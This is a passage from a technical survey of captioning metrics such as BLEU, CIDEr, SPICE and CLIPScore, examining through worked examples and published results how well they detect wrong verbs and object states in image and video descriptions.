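Deccan AI offers the captions and corrections on request through its data site, so it may have an interest in showing that human correction reveals more than automatic scores. One annotator judged each caption. A reviewer then checked the work but could see the first verdict, and changed only 20 of 1,143, so the study doesn't measure how often two people would independently agree. Inconsistent verdicts could explain some of BLEU's failure, although they would also lower the AUC of a good score.

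The references are also unusual because they are machine captions that people approved or edited. A corrected caption typically kept 93.5 per cent of the words in its draft. References that people wrote from scratch might give a different result.

The main limitation for action claims is that the study uses one label, "factual error", for a wrong person, object, action, attribute, number or place. It therefore shows that BLEU-4 could not find faulty captions in general, but not how BLEU-4 did on faulty actions. Nine of the clips play backwards and could be used to test direction, but the main results pool them with the rest.

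### Errors that readers miss in a summary

The same annotators also judged the timelines window by window, giving 4,672 verdicts. They recorded more errors of every kind than in the overviews.

| Kind of error | Captions with the error in the overview (%) | Captions with the error in any window (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 23.3 | 33.9 |
| Important omission | 11.5 | 17.9 |
| Camera or shot error | 2.7 | 12.8 |
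| Unsupported inference | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Wrong order or timing | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Camera errors increased most, and they are often also false claims about actions, because a model may describe camera movement as object movement. In one clip, small dark balls rolled towards the background while the camera moved forward, but Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that they rolled "towards the foreground".

*Similar Scores, Opposite Failures* attributes part of the increase to closer reading. Another part comes from the form, which had a separate camera field for every window and so forced the model to make a claim about the camera each time. The timelines also had more room for mistakes because their median length was 224 words, more than twice that of the overviews. It is therefore hard to tell how many errors the annotators overlooked in the overviews and how many the overviews never contained. Still, 35.1 per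 cent of the accepted overviews came with a timeline in which the same annotator rejected at least one window. Someone who approves a model based on its summaries may be approving many faulty descriptions of individual moments.

The labels also show differences that can't be seen in an acceptance rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B had acceptance rates of 58.7 and 54.1 per cent, which is not a statistically significant difference. But Qwen3.8-27B made factual errors in 46.4 per cent of its captions, compared with 30.3 per cent for Gemini. Gemini left out something important more often, in 23.9 per cent of captions compared with 19.3 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B. Gemini's failings would be less of a problem for the man on the train.

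Across the six models, the rate of omission was unrelated to the rate of invention. The researchers warn that it is easy to find a trade-off between the two by mistake. Among rejected windows alone, omissions and factual errors seem to exclude each other, because a window needs only one of them to be rejected. The relationship disappears once the accepted windows are included.

The study also tried to measure how serious the errors were by how much text annotators had to rewrite. Muse Spark 1.2 had the second-highest acceptance rate but came last by this measure. A window needed a nearly complete rewrite in 16.3 per cent of its captions, compared with 5.8 per cent of Qwen3.8-Max's. But the size of a correction has the same weakness as BLEU. The researchers acknowledge that a one-word change that reverses a claim counts as minor, so replacing "opening" with "closing" would be a minor correction.

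Household footage was the hardest for the models. Reviewers accepted 54.5 per cent of overviews of domestic scenes, compared with 72.6 per cent in the category for people and their activities. Home robots and wearable assistants would mostly process household footage.

### Grading the verb and the state separately

A single grade for a whole caption can hide a wrong action, even when people assign the grade. The obvious remedy is to grade the action separately. *Rigel* describes a caption that says a girl "is jumping in the air" although she is not, and people still gave it an average of 0.63 out of 1. In another example, the reference describes a boy who rides a bicycle through the woods and jumps a hurdle. A caption that mentions only someone riding a bike down a road got a full 1.00, even though it leaves out the jump. These are only two cases, but they show how lenient raters can be about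 a wrong or missing action.

*EgoActionBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2026) breaks first-person video into 41,132 short actions, such as picking up a spoon, stirring and putting it down, with a median length of 0.6 seconds. A language model compares each reference action with what the captioner wrote about that moment, grading the verb, objects, tools and type of motion separately. A program checks whether the caption names the correct hand. The model is given only text. It accepts different words with the same meaning and gives no credit for a missing or contradictory verb, so if the reference verb is "closing", "shutting" should pass and "opening" should fail.

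GPT-6 Astra was the best of the models tested, scoring 63.3 out of 100 for verbs and 69.9 for objects. People who independently annotated the same videos scored 94.5 and 95.1. An action missing from the caption counts as zero for the verb, so both omissions and wrong verbs lowered Astra's verb score. Short actions were the hardest, with Astra averaging 51.9 across the four kinds of content for actions lasting less than half a second and 76.8 for those lasting five seconds or more.

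Separate grades are most useful when two systems differ in one ability. Flora, a captioning system for robotics, and CapRL-Video-4B, a general video captioner, recognise objects about equally well (object scores of 37.3 and 39.0), but Flora is much better at recognising actions (verb scores of 41.4 and 28.7).

In *PhysCapBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) also grade object states separately. Their benchmark compares captions of 1,500 videos with human-verified references along seven dimensions. "Actions and motion" covers the action and its direction, while "States and outcomes" covers initial and final states and the changes between them. They argue that a caption can summarise a task correctly while leaving out the state changes that make up the task. In one of their examples, the caption describes contact with an object but omits that the object then regains its shape.

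The overall score is the average of the dimensions, so it can still hide errors in actions or states. A caption with no marks for actions and full marks for the other six dimensions would score 86 out of 100. Judging how well a caption describes actions or states therefore requires looking at the separate grades for those two dimensions.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether such details matter in practice by adding physical detail to the instructions used to train robot control programs. On one set of simulated tasks, one program's success rate rose from 37.5 to 45.0 per cent. The added detail covered more than actions and states, so the gain can't be credited to those alone.

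Neither of these benchmarks is designed to test BLEU. *BEiTScore* includes tests similar to the refrigerator and knife examples, using captions that replace the action or swap the person acting with the person acted upon, but it covers only reference-free scores. *EgoActionBench* would allow a direct test of overlap scores because each of its pairs of reference and candidate actions already has a verdict on the verb. One could calculate BLEU for these pairs and see whether those with the right verb score higher.

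### What researchers report now

Overlap scores remain common in papers about video, usually alongside a more specific measure. *Neurons* (2025), which reconstructs videos from brain scans, reports BLEU and CIDEr for its generated captions, along with verb accuracy. A program extracts the verbs from the generated and reference captions and represents each as a list of numbers based on the contexts in which the word occurs. It counts a generated verb as correct if its similarity to a reference verb is above 0.8. This is better than requiring the same word, but opposites such as "opening" and "closing" also occur in similar contexts, so "opening" could score closer to "closing" than "shutting" does.

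*GTASA* (2026) lists BLEU-4, METEOR, CIDEr, ROUGE-L and SPICE, and has a jury of models rank descriptions. It instructs the jury to penalize missing people most, then missing actions, then misidentified actions or objects, such as eating in place of drinking. This order seems wrong for a wearable assistant or a blind reader, because a false action misleads more than a missing one. In one example, the jury ranked a machine description above the human reference because the machine description covered more of the events, even though it got some people and actions wrong.

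*EgoCaptioner* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows current practice in first-person captioning. It compares its model with 14 others and reports BLEU-4, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr on EgoMe, a collection of first-person videos with reference captions. To test whether the captions contain useful facts, it also uses EgoTempo, a set of questions about first-person videos. A language model answers each question from the caption alone, and a separate call to the same model checks the answer. The paper also reports the overall score on PhysCapBench. The table gives some of the results.

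| Captioning model | BLEU-4 | METEOR | CIDEr | EgoTempo answers correct (%) | PhysCapBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.28 | 16.12 | 0.00 | 52.6 | 84.87 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2.62 | 19.27 | 0.79 | 41.2 | 82.77 |
| EgoCaptioner | 4.03 | 20.40 | 0.65 | 38.4 | 78.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.32 | 18.62 | 5.61 | 23.6 | 75.06 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.65 | 17.58 | 4.01 | 21.6 | 51.24 |
| EgoGPT | 2.01 | 14.17 | 2.50 | 9.2 | 32.92 |

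GPT-6 Astra's captions supported the most correct answers on EgoTempo and scored highest on PhysCapBench, but their CIDEr score was 0.00. Their BLEU-4 was also lower than EgoGPT's, whose captions supported correct answers to fewer than one question in ten. This is likely because Astra writes much longer descriptions than the EgoMe references, so most of its n-grams have no match there.

Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between BLEU-4 and PhysCapBench is −0.02, so the two are unrelated. For METEOR and PhysCapBench, it is 0.48. The correlation between BLEU-4 and EgoTempo is 0.14, excluding one model that answered from the video itself. Some of the disagreement arises because the scores come from different sets of videos, and PhysCapBench and EgoTempo both cover more than actions and states. But a developer using only BLEU-4 would have ranked GPT-6 Astra thirteenth out of 15.

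## CIDEr and SPICE: weighting words and comparing parsed facts

CIDEr and SPICE are later scores meant to correct weaknesses of BLEU. CIDEr gives rarer words more weight, and SPICE compares facts parsed from the captions instead of sequences of words.

### How CIDEr weights words

CIDEr stands for "consensus-based image description evaluation". Vedantam and colleagues designed it to reward a candidate for resembling what most people write about a picture. The program first reduces each word to its stem, so that "fishes", "fishing" and "fished" all count as "fish". It then gives every n-gram in a caption a weight:

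weight = (occurrences in the caption / n-grams in the caption) × log(pictures in the collection / pictures whose references contain the n-gram)

This is the tf-idf weight ("term frequency–inverse document frequency"), which comes from text search. An n-gram that occurs in the references of every picture has a weight of log 1, or 0. Such an n-gram gives little information about any particular picture, so matching it adds nothing to the score.

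To compare a candidate with a reference, CIDEr treats the two lists of weights as vectors and calculates the cosine of the angle between them. For n-grams of length n, with m references, this gives:

CIDErₙ = (1/m) Σ g(c) · g(s) / (‖g(c)‖ ‖g(s)‖)

The vector g(c) holds the candidate's n-gram weights, and g(s) holds those of one reference. The dot product multiplies the two weights of each shared n-gram and adds up the results, and ‖g‖ is the length of a vector. The cosine is 1 if the vectors are proportional and 0 if the captions share no n-gram with a weight above 0. Unmatched n-grams in either caption lower the cosine, so it reflects both precision and recall. The final score is the plain average of CIDEr₁ to CIDEr₄.

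### The refrigerator captions under CIDEr

Suppose a test collection has 1,000 pictures. All of the following frequencies are invented. "The", "is", "of" and "a" occur in the references of every picture, "man", "door" and "white" in those of 100, and "refrigerator", "closing", "opening" and "shutting" in those of 10 each. With logarithms to base 10, the weights are 0, 1 and 2. (The base makes no difference to the cosine, and neither does the division by caption length.)

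The reference "the man is closing the door of the white refrigerator" then has three words of weight 1 and two of weight 2, so its squared length is 11. A candidate with "opening" in place of "closing" has the same length, but the verbs don't match, so the dot product is 7. Its cosine for single words is 7/11, or 0.636. Without the rarity weights it would be 0.938, so the weights make the penalty for the wrong verb much larger.

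If all the longer n-grams are equally rare, their cosines are 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7, the same as BLEU's precisions, and the CIDEr score is 0.617. Real collections contain "the man" more often than "is closing", so the wrong verb would usually lower the score somewhat more than this.

CIDEr also distinguishes a changed verb from a changed article. "The man is closing a door of the white refrigerator" scores 0.708, although BLEU gives it the same score as the "opening" caption.

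The caption with "shutting", however, also scores 0.617. CIDEr has no list of synonyms, so a true verb and a false one lower the score by the same amount if they are equally rare. If "shutting" occurs in the references of only one picture, its weight rises to 3 and the true caption's score drops to 0.590, below that of the false one. An accurate but unusual verb can therefore lower the score more than a common verb that reverses the action.

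Additional references help less with CIDEr than with BLEU, because CIDEr averages over references. Suppose five people wrote the refrigerator caption, four with "closing" and one with "shutting". The "shutting" candidate would score 1 on BLEU but only 0.694 on CIDEr, where the "opening" candidate would score 0.617. Averaging helps if one of the five writers got the action wrong, because a candidate that repeats the mistake gains only a little, but it also limits the gain from matching a writer who used a correct but unusual word.

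The weights also depend on the collection, so the same candidate and reference could get different scores in different test sets. In a test set of only kitchen clips, "refrigerator" would count for less and an unusual verb for relatively more. Rarity is only a rough guide to importance. "Open" and "closed" apply to many objects and may be common in a collection of household scenes, so they could get low weights even when a person needs to know whether the refrigerator is open.

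Stemming also makes "the door is closing" and "the door is closed" identical, although the first describes a movement and the second a state.

### Fifty references and a question about similarity

Vedantam and colleagues needed many references per picture to measure consensus. They collected 50 captions per picture, each from a different person, for 1,000 photographs (Pascal-50S) and 500 clip-art scenes (Abstract-50S). The instructions asked for the main aspects of the scene and for descriptions that other people would be likely to give. This suits a consensus measure, but it gives writers little reason to mention a drawer that is slightly open.

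A pilot study with up to 100 references per picture suggested that five might be too few. ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words, agreed with human judgements 63 per cent of the time with one reference and 77 per cent with five. CIDEr and ROUGE-1 continued to improve until about 50 references.

With 48 references, CIDEr agreed with the raters' choice of the more similar candidate on 84 per cent of the pairs in each collection. To find out how well people could do, Vedantam and colleagues split the references in half. Human choices based on one half predicted those based on the other 90 per cent of the time on Pascal-50S and 83 per cent on Abstract-50S. CIDEr scored 82 per cent on both.

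These results justify CIDEr as a measure of resemblance. Vedantam and colleagues report in their appendix that removing the rarity weights made it significantly worse. But with five references, the usual number, METEOR did better than CIDEr on Pascal-50S, probably because METEOR matches synonyms.

The pairs also don't test whether a metric catches small errors of fact. The deliberately false captions described other pictures, chosen at random, and CIDEr agreed with people on 99.7 per cent of those pairs in Pascal-50S. Agreement dropped to 71.8 per cent when both captions were human descriptions of the right picture. No group paired a true caption with a copy that reversed the action.

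### What CIDEr-D changes

Developers who train a model to raise a score may get high scores for bad captions. Vedantam and colleagues foresaw this and made three changes for CIDEr-D, the version on the COCO server:

- It does not reduce words to stems, so a caption has to use the right form of a word.
- It lowers the score when the candidate and reference differ in length, because plain CIDEr sometimes gave long captions higher scores for repeating words the model was confident about.
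- It gives no credit for repeating an n-gram more often than the reference does, which stops a model from padding a caption to the right length.

The length penalty multiplies the similarity to each reference by e^(−d²/72), where d is the difference in length in words. A candidate 6 words longer than the reference keeps 61 per cent of its score, and one 20 words longer keeps 0.4 per cent. That could explain why GPT-6 Astra's detailed captions of first-person video scored 0.00 on CIDEr, since a long description scores close to zero against short references even when its verbs are accurate.

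CIDEr-D also multiplies the result by 10, and most papers multiply it by another 100. In those papers, an exact copy of a single reference would score 1,000, and a published score of 120 corresponds to an average similarity of 0.12.

CIDEr-D doesn't use stemming, so it can distinguish "closing" from "closed" but no longer matches "closes" with "closing". A change of tense now lowers the score as much as a false verb of the same rarity. The "opening" and "shutting" captions are as long as the reference and repeat nothing, so their CIDEr-D scores are ten times their CIDEr scores and still equal to each other.

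### How SPICE compares facts

Anderson and colleagues designed SPICE ("semantic propositional image caption evaluation") around the idea that a person judging a caption checks the separate statements in it, so the metric does not count n-grams. For example, "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" states that there is a girl, that she is young, that she is standing, that there is a court, that it is a tennis court, and that the girl is on top of it.

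To extract such statements, a parser finds the grammatical links between the words, and nine simple rules turn those links into tuples. Each tuple contains an object, an object and its attribute, or two objects and the relation between them. SPICE pools the tuples from all reference captions for a picture and merges objects whose names are synonyms.

Two tuples match if their words have the same dictionary form or belong to the same synset, which is WordNet's term for a set of words that can express one concept. Every part of the tuple has to match, and there is no partial credit. If m tuples match, the candidate has c tuples and the pooled references have r, the score is:

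precision = m/c

recall = m/r

SPICE = 2m / (c + r)

This is the F-score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose the program parses "the man is closing the door of the white refrigerator" into six tuples:

- (man)
- (door)
- (refrigerator)
- (refrigerator, white)
- (man, close, door)
- (door, of, refrigerator)

With "opening", only the fifth tuple changes, so five of six tuples match on both sides and the score is 0.833. With "shutting", all six should match, because Open English Wordnet, an updated version of WordNet, puts "shut" and "close" in one synset and lists "open" as the opposite of "close". SPICE therefore distinguishes the true verb from the false one, like METEOR but unlike BLEU and CIDEr.

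SPICE also deducts less for omitting a fact than for stating a false one. A candidate that mentions the man and the door of the white refrigerator but no action has five tuples, all of which match, and scores 10/11, or 0.909. This is higher than the "opening" caption's score and lower than the "shutting" caption's, which is the right order for someone who relies on captions.

SPICE's tuples also tie a state to its object. In the kitchen with a closed refrigerator and an open drawer, the false candidate "the refrigerator is open" got a perfect BLEU-2 score. SPICE matches "refrigerator" to the references but not "refrigerator, open". If the references contain five tuples, the false caption scores 0.286 and "the refrigerator is closed" scores 0.571.

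The table compares the two scores on all the test captions, each with its single reference. In the drawer caption, CIDEr gives "leaves", "drawer", "open" and "closed" a weight of 2, the other new words a weight of 1, and the word "and" a weight of 0.

| Candidate | Truth | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| the man is opening the door of the white refrigerator | false | 0.617 | 0.833 |
| the man is shutting the door of the white refrigerator | true | 0.617 | 1.000 |
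| someone shuts the fridge | true | 0 | 0 |
| the man walks away and leaves the kitchen drawer closed | false | 0.843 | 0.833 |
| the man hands the knife to the woman | false | 0.689 | 0.600 |

The SPICE scores depend on how the captions are parsed. For the drawer example, the assumed parse has six tuples, one of which gives the state. For the knife example, it has three objects and two relations, and both relations are wrong in the candidate.

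"Someone shuts the fridge" scores zero on both CIDEr and SPICE. CIDEr matches only "the", which has no weight. SPICE can't match "someone" with "man", or "fridge" with "refrigerator", which belong to separate synsets in Sanat's *WordNet*.

Better word choices would not help much. "The man shuts the refrigerator" has the right man, action and refrigerator, but it links the man to the refrigerator, while the reference links him to the door. The relation doesn't match, so the caption scores 0.444, about half the score of the false "opening" caption.

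In the knife example, "The man gets the knife from the woman" is true, but it also scores 0.600 under a comparable parse because both of its relations use words that aren't in the reference.

### The small share of actions in SPICE

SPICE was designed around nouns rather than actions. Anderson and colleagues considered the approach used in MEANT, a translation score that works out who did what to whom and begins by matching verbs. They rejected it because so many captions lack a meaningful verb.

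This is a reasonable choice for COCO photographs, but it makes an action one tuple among many. A wrong verb lowers the score of a six-tuple caption by a sixth and that of a 30-tuple caption by a thirtieth. Getting the colour of the refrigerator wrong lowers the score as much as getting the action wrong.

An action doesn't always appear among the relations either. In the tennis example, the program attaches "standing" to the girl alone, as it does "young". Relations also include words that aren't actions, such as "on", "in" and "of". The relation score is therefore not a score for actions, even though some relations are actions.

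Synonym matching can also treat different actions as the same. "Hold", "carry" and "bear" share a synset in Open English Wordnet, so SPICE could accept a caption that says a woman is carrying a tray when she is only holding it.

SPICE can also miss errors about object states because it keeps only one entry for each type of object, however many the picture shows. If a kitchen has one open drawer and one closed drawer, and the references mention both, SPICE gives "drawer" both attributes. Every fact in a caption that confuses the two drawers can then match the references.

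Parsing errors also affect the score. "Leaves the kitchen drawer open" is harder to parse than "the open kitchen drawer" because the state comes after the noun and depends on the verb "leaves". If the parser missed the last word of both the reference and the candidate, the false "closed" caption would score a perfect 1. Anderson and colleagues expected SPICE to improve with better parsers and hoped to measure how much perfect parses would help.

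### Separate scores for objects, relations and attributes

Because SPICE compares separate tuples, its results can be broken down by tuple type. Anderson and colleagues did this for the 2015 COCO contest, using word lists to pick out colours, numbers and sizes. The table shows results for the human captions and three of the machine systems.

| Captions by | Objects | Relations | Attributes | Colour | Count |
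|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.190 | 0.023 | 0.054 | 0.055 | 0.095 |
| MSR | 0.176 | 0.018 | 0.039 | 0.063 | 0.033 |
| Berkeley LRCN | 0.170 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| Montreal/Toronto | 0.171 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.002 |

The human captions scored only 0.023 on relations, but even an accurate caption would score low here. Each picture had forty references, and a single caption can repeat only a few of the facts they contain, so recall is bound to be low. According to the SPICE software's documentation, reproduced in ecosyste.ms' *Semantic Propositional Image Caption Evaluation*, total scores typically lie between 0.03 and 0.07 with forty references and between 0.15 and 0.20 with five.

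But every column used the same number of references, and people still scored eight times as high on objects as on relations. A relation matches only if both objects and the word linking them match, and writers use many different words for the same relation.

More worryingly, captions from two early neural models scored as high on relations as human captions did. People rated the human captions best in that contest, and those captions also had the highest overall SPICE score. The relation score alone would therefore be a poor basis for claiming that a captioner describes actions as well as a person.

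MSR scored higher than people on colour, but this hardly shows that it recognised colours better. The colour sub-score measures agreement with the references, including on which colours are worth mentioning.

Still, separating the results is useful, and the software can report subsets of tuples and print the ones it extracted. A developer could score states with a list of words such as "open", "closed", "full" and "empty", and actions with a list of verbs, wherever the parser has put those words. Separate scores would at least stop correct nouns from hiding a wrong verb, but they would not help when references use different words or don't mention the state.

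### Training captioners to raise CIDEr

Captioning models traditionally learned by predicting the next word of a human caption. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, trained them further to raise CIDEr-D itself. The model writes a caption by choosing words partly at random, and the program compares its score with that of the caption the model would normally write:

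advantage = score of the sampled caption − score of the usual caption

If the advantage is positive, training makes the sampled caption more likely. If it is negative, training makes it less likely.

With the refrigerator reference, a model that usually writes "opening" is clearly rewarded for producing "closing". It gets no reward for "shutting" if that word is as rare as "opening", because the two captions score the same. If "shutting" is rarer, the advantage is negative, and training steers the model away from a true caption and back towards a false one. Other references could change this only if one of them contains "shutting".

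Training on CIDEr also raised the other scores. The table shows Rennie and colleagues' results for one model on COCO, with a column for each kind of training.

| Score | Trained on next word only | Trained on CIDEr | Trained on BLEU | Trained on ROUGE-L | Trained on METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 90.9 | 106.3 | 94.4 | 97.7 | 80.5 |
| BLEU-4 | 28.6 | 31.9 | 33.2 | 31.6 | 25.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 52.3 | 54.3 | 53.9 | 55.4 | 51.3 |
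| METEOR | 24.1 | 25.5 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 25.9 |

Each score was highest for the model trained on it. Training on METEOR lowered all the other scores, so a gain in one score does not necessarily mean that the captions are better overall. CIDEr was the best score to train on overall, and a group of four models trained on it raised the best CIDEr result on the COCO server from 104.9 to 114.7.

When several overlap scores rise together, they do not independently confirm an improvement, because they all count shared words. *simNet* (2018) interprets the rise in BLEU-4 after training on CIDEr as evidence that such training produces more n-gram matches.

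SPICE's sub-scores show more clearly what else changes. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention* reports them for its Up-Down model before and after training on CIDEr. The sub-scores here are multiplied by 100.

| *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017) | Objects | Relations | Attributes | Colour | Count | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on CIDEr | 37.1 | 5.8 | 9.2 | 12.7 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
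| After training on CIDEr | 39.1 | 6.5 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 18.4 | 3.2 |

The model's scores rose most for counting and slightly for relations, so the training did more than teach it stock phrases. But its scores for colour and size fell. These results can't show whether its verbs became more accurate, because the relation score also covers prepositions.

Rennie and colleagues found that their best CIDEr-trained models described unusual pictures more accurately and with more confidence. Before CIDEr training, one model's caption for a picture of a boat beside a building included the phrase "a blue of a building". After training, it recognised the boat. Their weaker models also became more confident but still got the picture wrong, and one described it as a statue of a man on a bike.

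The training also exposed a loophole that CIDEr-D's safeguards had not closed. Much of the gain in score came from fragments such as "with a" and "and a". Rennie and colleagues fixed this by counting the end of the sentence as a word, so a caption that broke off after "with a" earned much less.

SPICE is easier to exploit. Anderson and colleagues warned that a model could produce objects, attributes and relations while neglecting grammar, because SPICE assumes that captions are well formed. They suggested adding a measure of fluency where that assumption doesn't hold. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2016) confirmed the risk in *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr*, where training on SPICE alone produced long captions full of repeated phrases. SPICE ignores repeated tuples, so the repetition did not lower the score.

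Liu and colleagues conclude that a score has to meet two conditions: captions that people consider good should score high, and captions that score high should be good. Tests on existing captions mostly check the first, while training a model on the score checks the second. Liu's team also reached the top of the COCO leaderboard with a simple model trained on a mix of BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr, but people strongly preferred the captions it produced when trained on SPICE and CIDEr together. *Context-Aware Visual Policy Network for Fine-Grained Image Captioning* (2019) got its best overall results with CIDEr alone or CIDEr with SPICE, though SPICE made training slower.

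CIDEr is still used for both training and evaluation. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) trains its model on CIDEr because it correlates better with human judgement, and *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses it to evaluate descriptions of traffic scenes.

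## CLIP-based scores: comparing the caption with the picture

A caption can be true without resembling any reference, so the obvious way to check it is to compare it with the picture. CLIPScore, which Hessel and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this automatically and without references. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with texts. CLIPScore achieved 80.8 per cent on the human-corrected captions, well ahead of the overlap scores, but few of those corrections changed an action.

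### How CLIP learns

CLIP's developers at OpenAI collected 400 million pairs of pictures and accompanying text from the web. They ran 500,000 search queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each.

The model has two networks. One turns a picture into a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the version Hessel and colleagues use, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. The similarity of a picture and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, the same measure CIDEr applies to its word weights.

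In training, the networks receive a batch of N pictures with their N texts and have to find out which text belongs to which picture. For picture i, training reduces this quantity:

lossᵢ = −log [ exp(sᵢᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ / t) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine between picture i and text j, the sum runs over all N texts, and t is a number that sets how much small differences in cosine count. The loss is close to zero when the picture's own text has by far the highest cosine. A second loss compares each text with all the pictures in the same way. Researchers call this contrastive training.

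Suppose one picture in the batch shows a man closing a refrigerator, and the other texts describe a beach, a bus and a birthday cake. The word "refrigerator" is enough to find the right text. A model that ignored the verb would have a noticeably higher loss only if the batch also contained a text about someone opening a refrigerator, which rarely happens in a random sample from the web.

### From a cosine to a score

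With c as the vector of the caption and v as the vector of the picture, the score is:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine, and most values lay between 0 and 0.4. The factor of 2.5 stretches that range to roughly 0 to 1 and doesn't affect the ranking. They also put "A photo depicts" in front of every caption because this slightly improved agreement with people. The score for a whole test set is the average over its captions. An ordinary graphics card can process about 4,000 captions a minute.

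If references are available, RefCLIPScore can use them as well. It is the harmonic mean of two numbers:

RefCLIPScore = 2AB / (A + B)

A is the CLIPScore, and B is the highest cosine similarity between the candidate caption and any reference caption, with negative values again set to 0. On Flickr8k-Expert, using the references raised Kendall's τ from 0.512 to 0.530.

CLIPScore depends only on how well a caption fits the picture, so the caption doesn't need a matching reference. "Someone shuts the fridge", which scored 0 on BLEU-4, CIDEr and SPICE, can therefore score well.

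The benefit is clearest where good references don't exist. Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on 2,800 ratings of alt text, the descriptions that Twitter users attach to pictures for blind readers. It reached a τ of 0.484. The best reference-based score, which had to use the tweet's text as its reference, reached 0.15, less than counting the words in the description (0.25). The raters were sighted experts, so the test can't show which descriptions blind readers would have preferred.

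The test pictures might have been in CLIP's training data, so Hessel and colleagues also tested CLIPScore on 250 of their own photographs that had never been online. In 86 per cent of cases, CLIPScore gave the higher score to the caption that most judges preferred. Always choosing the shorter caption would have matched the majority in 72 per cent.

On news photographs, CLIPScore agreed with people in only 65 per cent of cases, compared with 93 per cent for METEOR. The judges had to choose the caption closer to the original one, which favours overlap scores. But news captions also contain facts that the picture doesn't show, such as the reason for an event. Whether a half-open refrigerator door is opening or closing is also such a fact, so a score that has only the still picture can't check the word "closing".

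### Choosing among 504 verbs

Yao, Jarvis and Jiang (2025), in *Towards Robust Evaluation of Visual Activity Recognition*, tested whether CLIPScore can pick out the action in a picture. They used imSitu, a set of 126,102 pictures, each labelled with one of 504 verbs. For each picture, they calculated the CLIPScore of every verb on its own. The labelled verb scored highest for about 25 per cent of the pictures and was among the top five for less than half. Guessing would put it first in 0.2 per cent of cases, so the score contains some information about actions, but not much.

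Many of these misses are arguably not errors. The images in imSitu came from web searches for each verb, and the search word became the label. A search for "drawing" can return a picture of a teacher drawing on a board, which "teaching" describes just as accurately.

Yao and colleagues measured how common this is. They had two vision-language models list all the suitable verbs for each picture, then grouped similar picture-verb pairs into clusters, each meant to represent one sense. The average picture belonged to 3.6 clusters with one model's verbs and 4.4 with the other's. In one example, a person can correctly be described as "assembling" something (the task), "kneeling" (the posture) or "placing" a part (the movement of the hands).

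The correction can be large. GPT-4o mini, choosing from the same 504 verbs, matched the label for only 16 of 100 sampled pictures, but people accepted its verb for 56. CLIPScore's 25 per cent is therefore probably too low as well. The clusters aren't fully reliable, since they depend on what the models listed. For example, one cluster includes "carting" for a picture of someone riding a bike.

CLIPScore was nevertheless a poor measure of whether verbs were correct on those 100 pictures. Yao and colleagues counted a predicted verb as correct if its CLIPScore was at least as high as that of the labelled verb. For each system's first choice, this method agreed with people's judgements less well than requiring the exact label did. Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.33 for CLIPScore, 0.40 for the exact label and 0.57 for the clusters. When systems could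 give five verbs, CLIPScore agreed with people better than the exact label did (0.48 compared with 0.38).

CLIP may capture more about actions than these results suggest. Yao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on imSitu, using CLIP's image encoder, and it predicted the labelled verb 46 per cent of the time. Part of that gain must come from learning which verb the labels tend to use when several are true.

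### One wrong verb in a full caption

CLIP learned mostly from captions, so a single verb is an unusual input for it. Yao and colleagues therefore repeated the test with full sentences, where a picture's multiple senses matter less. They wrote a true caption for each picture, then replaced only the verb with an implausible or random one. For example, they changed "The man kneads clay at the garage" to "The man eats clay at the garage".

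The true captions averaged 27.4, those with an implausible verb 26.0 and those with a random verb 26.2. These figures are evidently cosines multiplied by 100. With the factor of 2.5, the CLIPScore therefore falls from about 0.69 for true captions to 0.65 for those with an implausible verb. A true caption and its false copy also had very similar text vectors, with an average cosine of 0.93.

A small drop in score would be enough to tell a true caption from its false copy if it happened every time, but we can't tell from averages how often it did. A CLIPScore on its own is nearly useless for spotting a wrong verb, because scores vary from picture to picture by far more than this drop, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 on the same scale. If the scores follow a bell curve, a true caption of one picture would score higher than a false caption of another only about 61 times in 100.

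RefCLIPScore separates true and false captions somewhat better. When the true caption is also the reference, Yao's averages give about 0.81 for the true caption and 0.76 for the false one. However, a true paraphrase with the same CLIPScore would need a cosine similarity of at least 0.86 with the reference to score higher than the false caption, so using references makes the score depend on wording again.

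### The same words in another order

Word order in a caption shows who gives a knife and who receives it. Ahmadi and Agrawal (2023), in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics*, tested how much word order affects three reference-free scores. They turned questions and answers about pictures into 214,354 caption-like sentences, then shuffled the words in each.

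CLIPScore failed to rank the correct sentence above the shuffled one in 34 per cent of cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. PAC-S, a 2023 score that uses a version of CLIP trained further on carefully chosen matching pairs, failed in 43 per cent. The paper's sentence about PAC-S could also mean that PAC-S succeeded in only 43 per cent, but its slightly higher average for the correct sentences fits the first reading better.

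Captioning models rarely write gibberish, so a more realistic test keeps the grammar and swaps the participants. For example, "the man is walking into a room" becomes "a room is walking into the man". The second sentence makes no sense, but it has exactly the same words, so a model that ignores word order would give both the same score.

*BEiTScore* repeats a common criticism of CLIP-based scores, that they often treat a caption as a bag of words. Contrastive training allows this for the same reason it allows a model to neglect verbs. A batch that contains "a man walks into a room" will hardly ever also contain "a room walks into a man", so the words "man" and "room" are enough to identify the right text. The model therefore gains almost nothing by learning which noun comes first.

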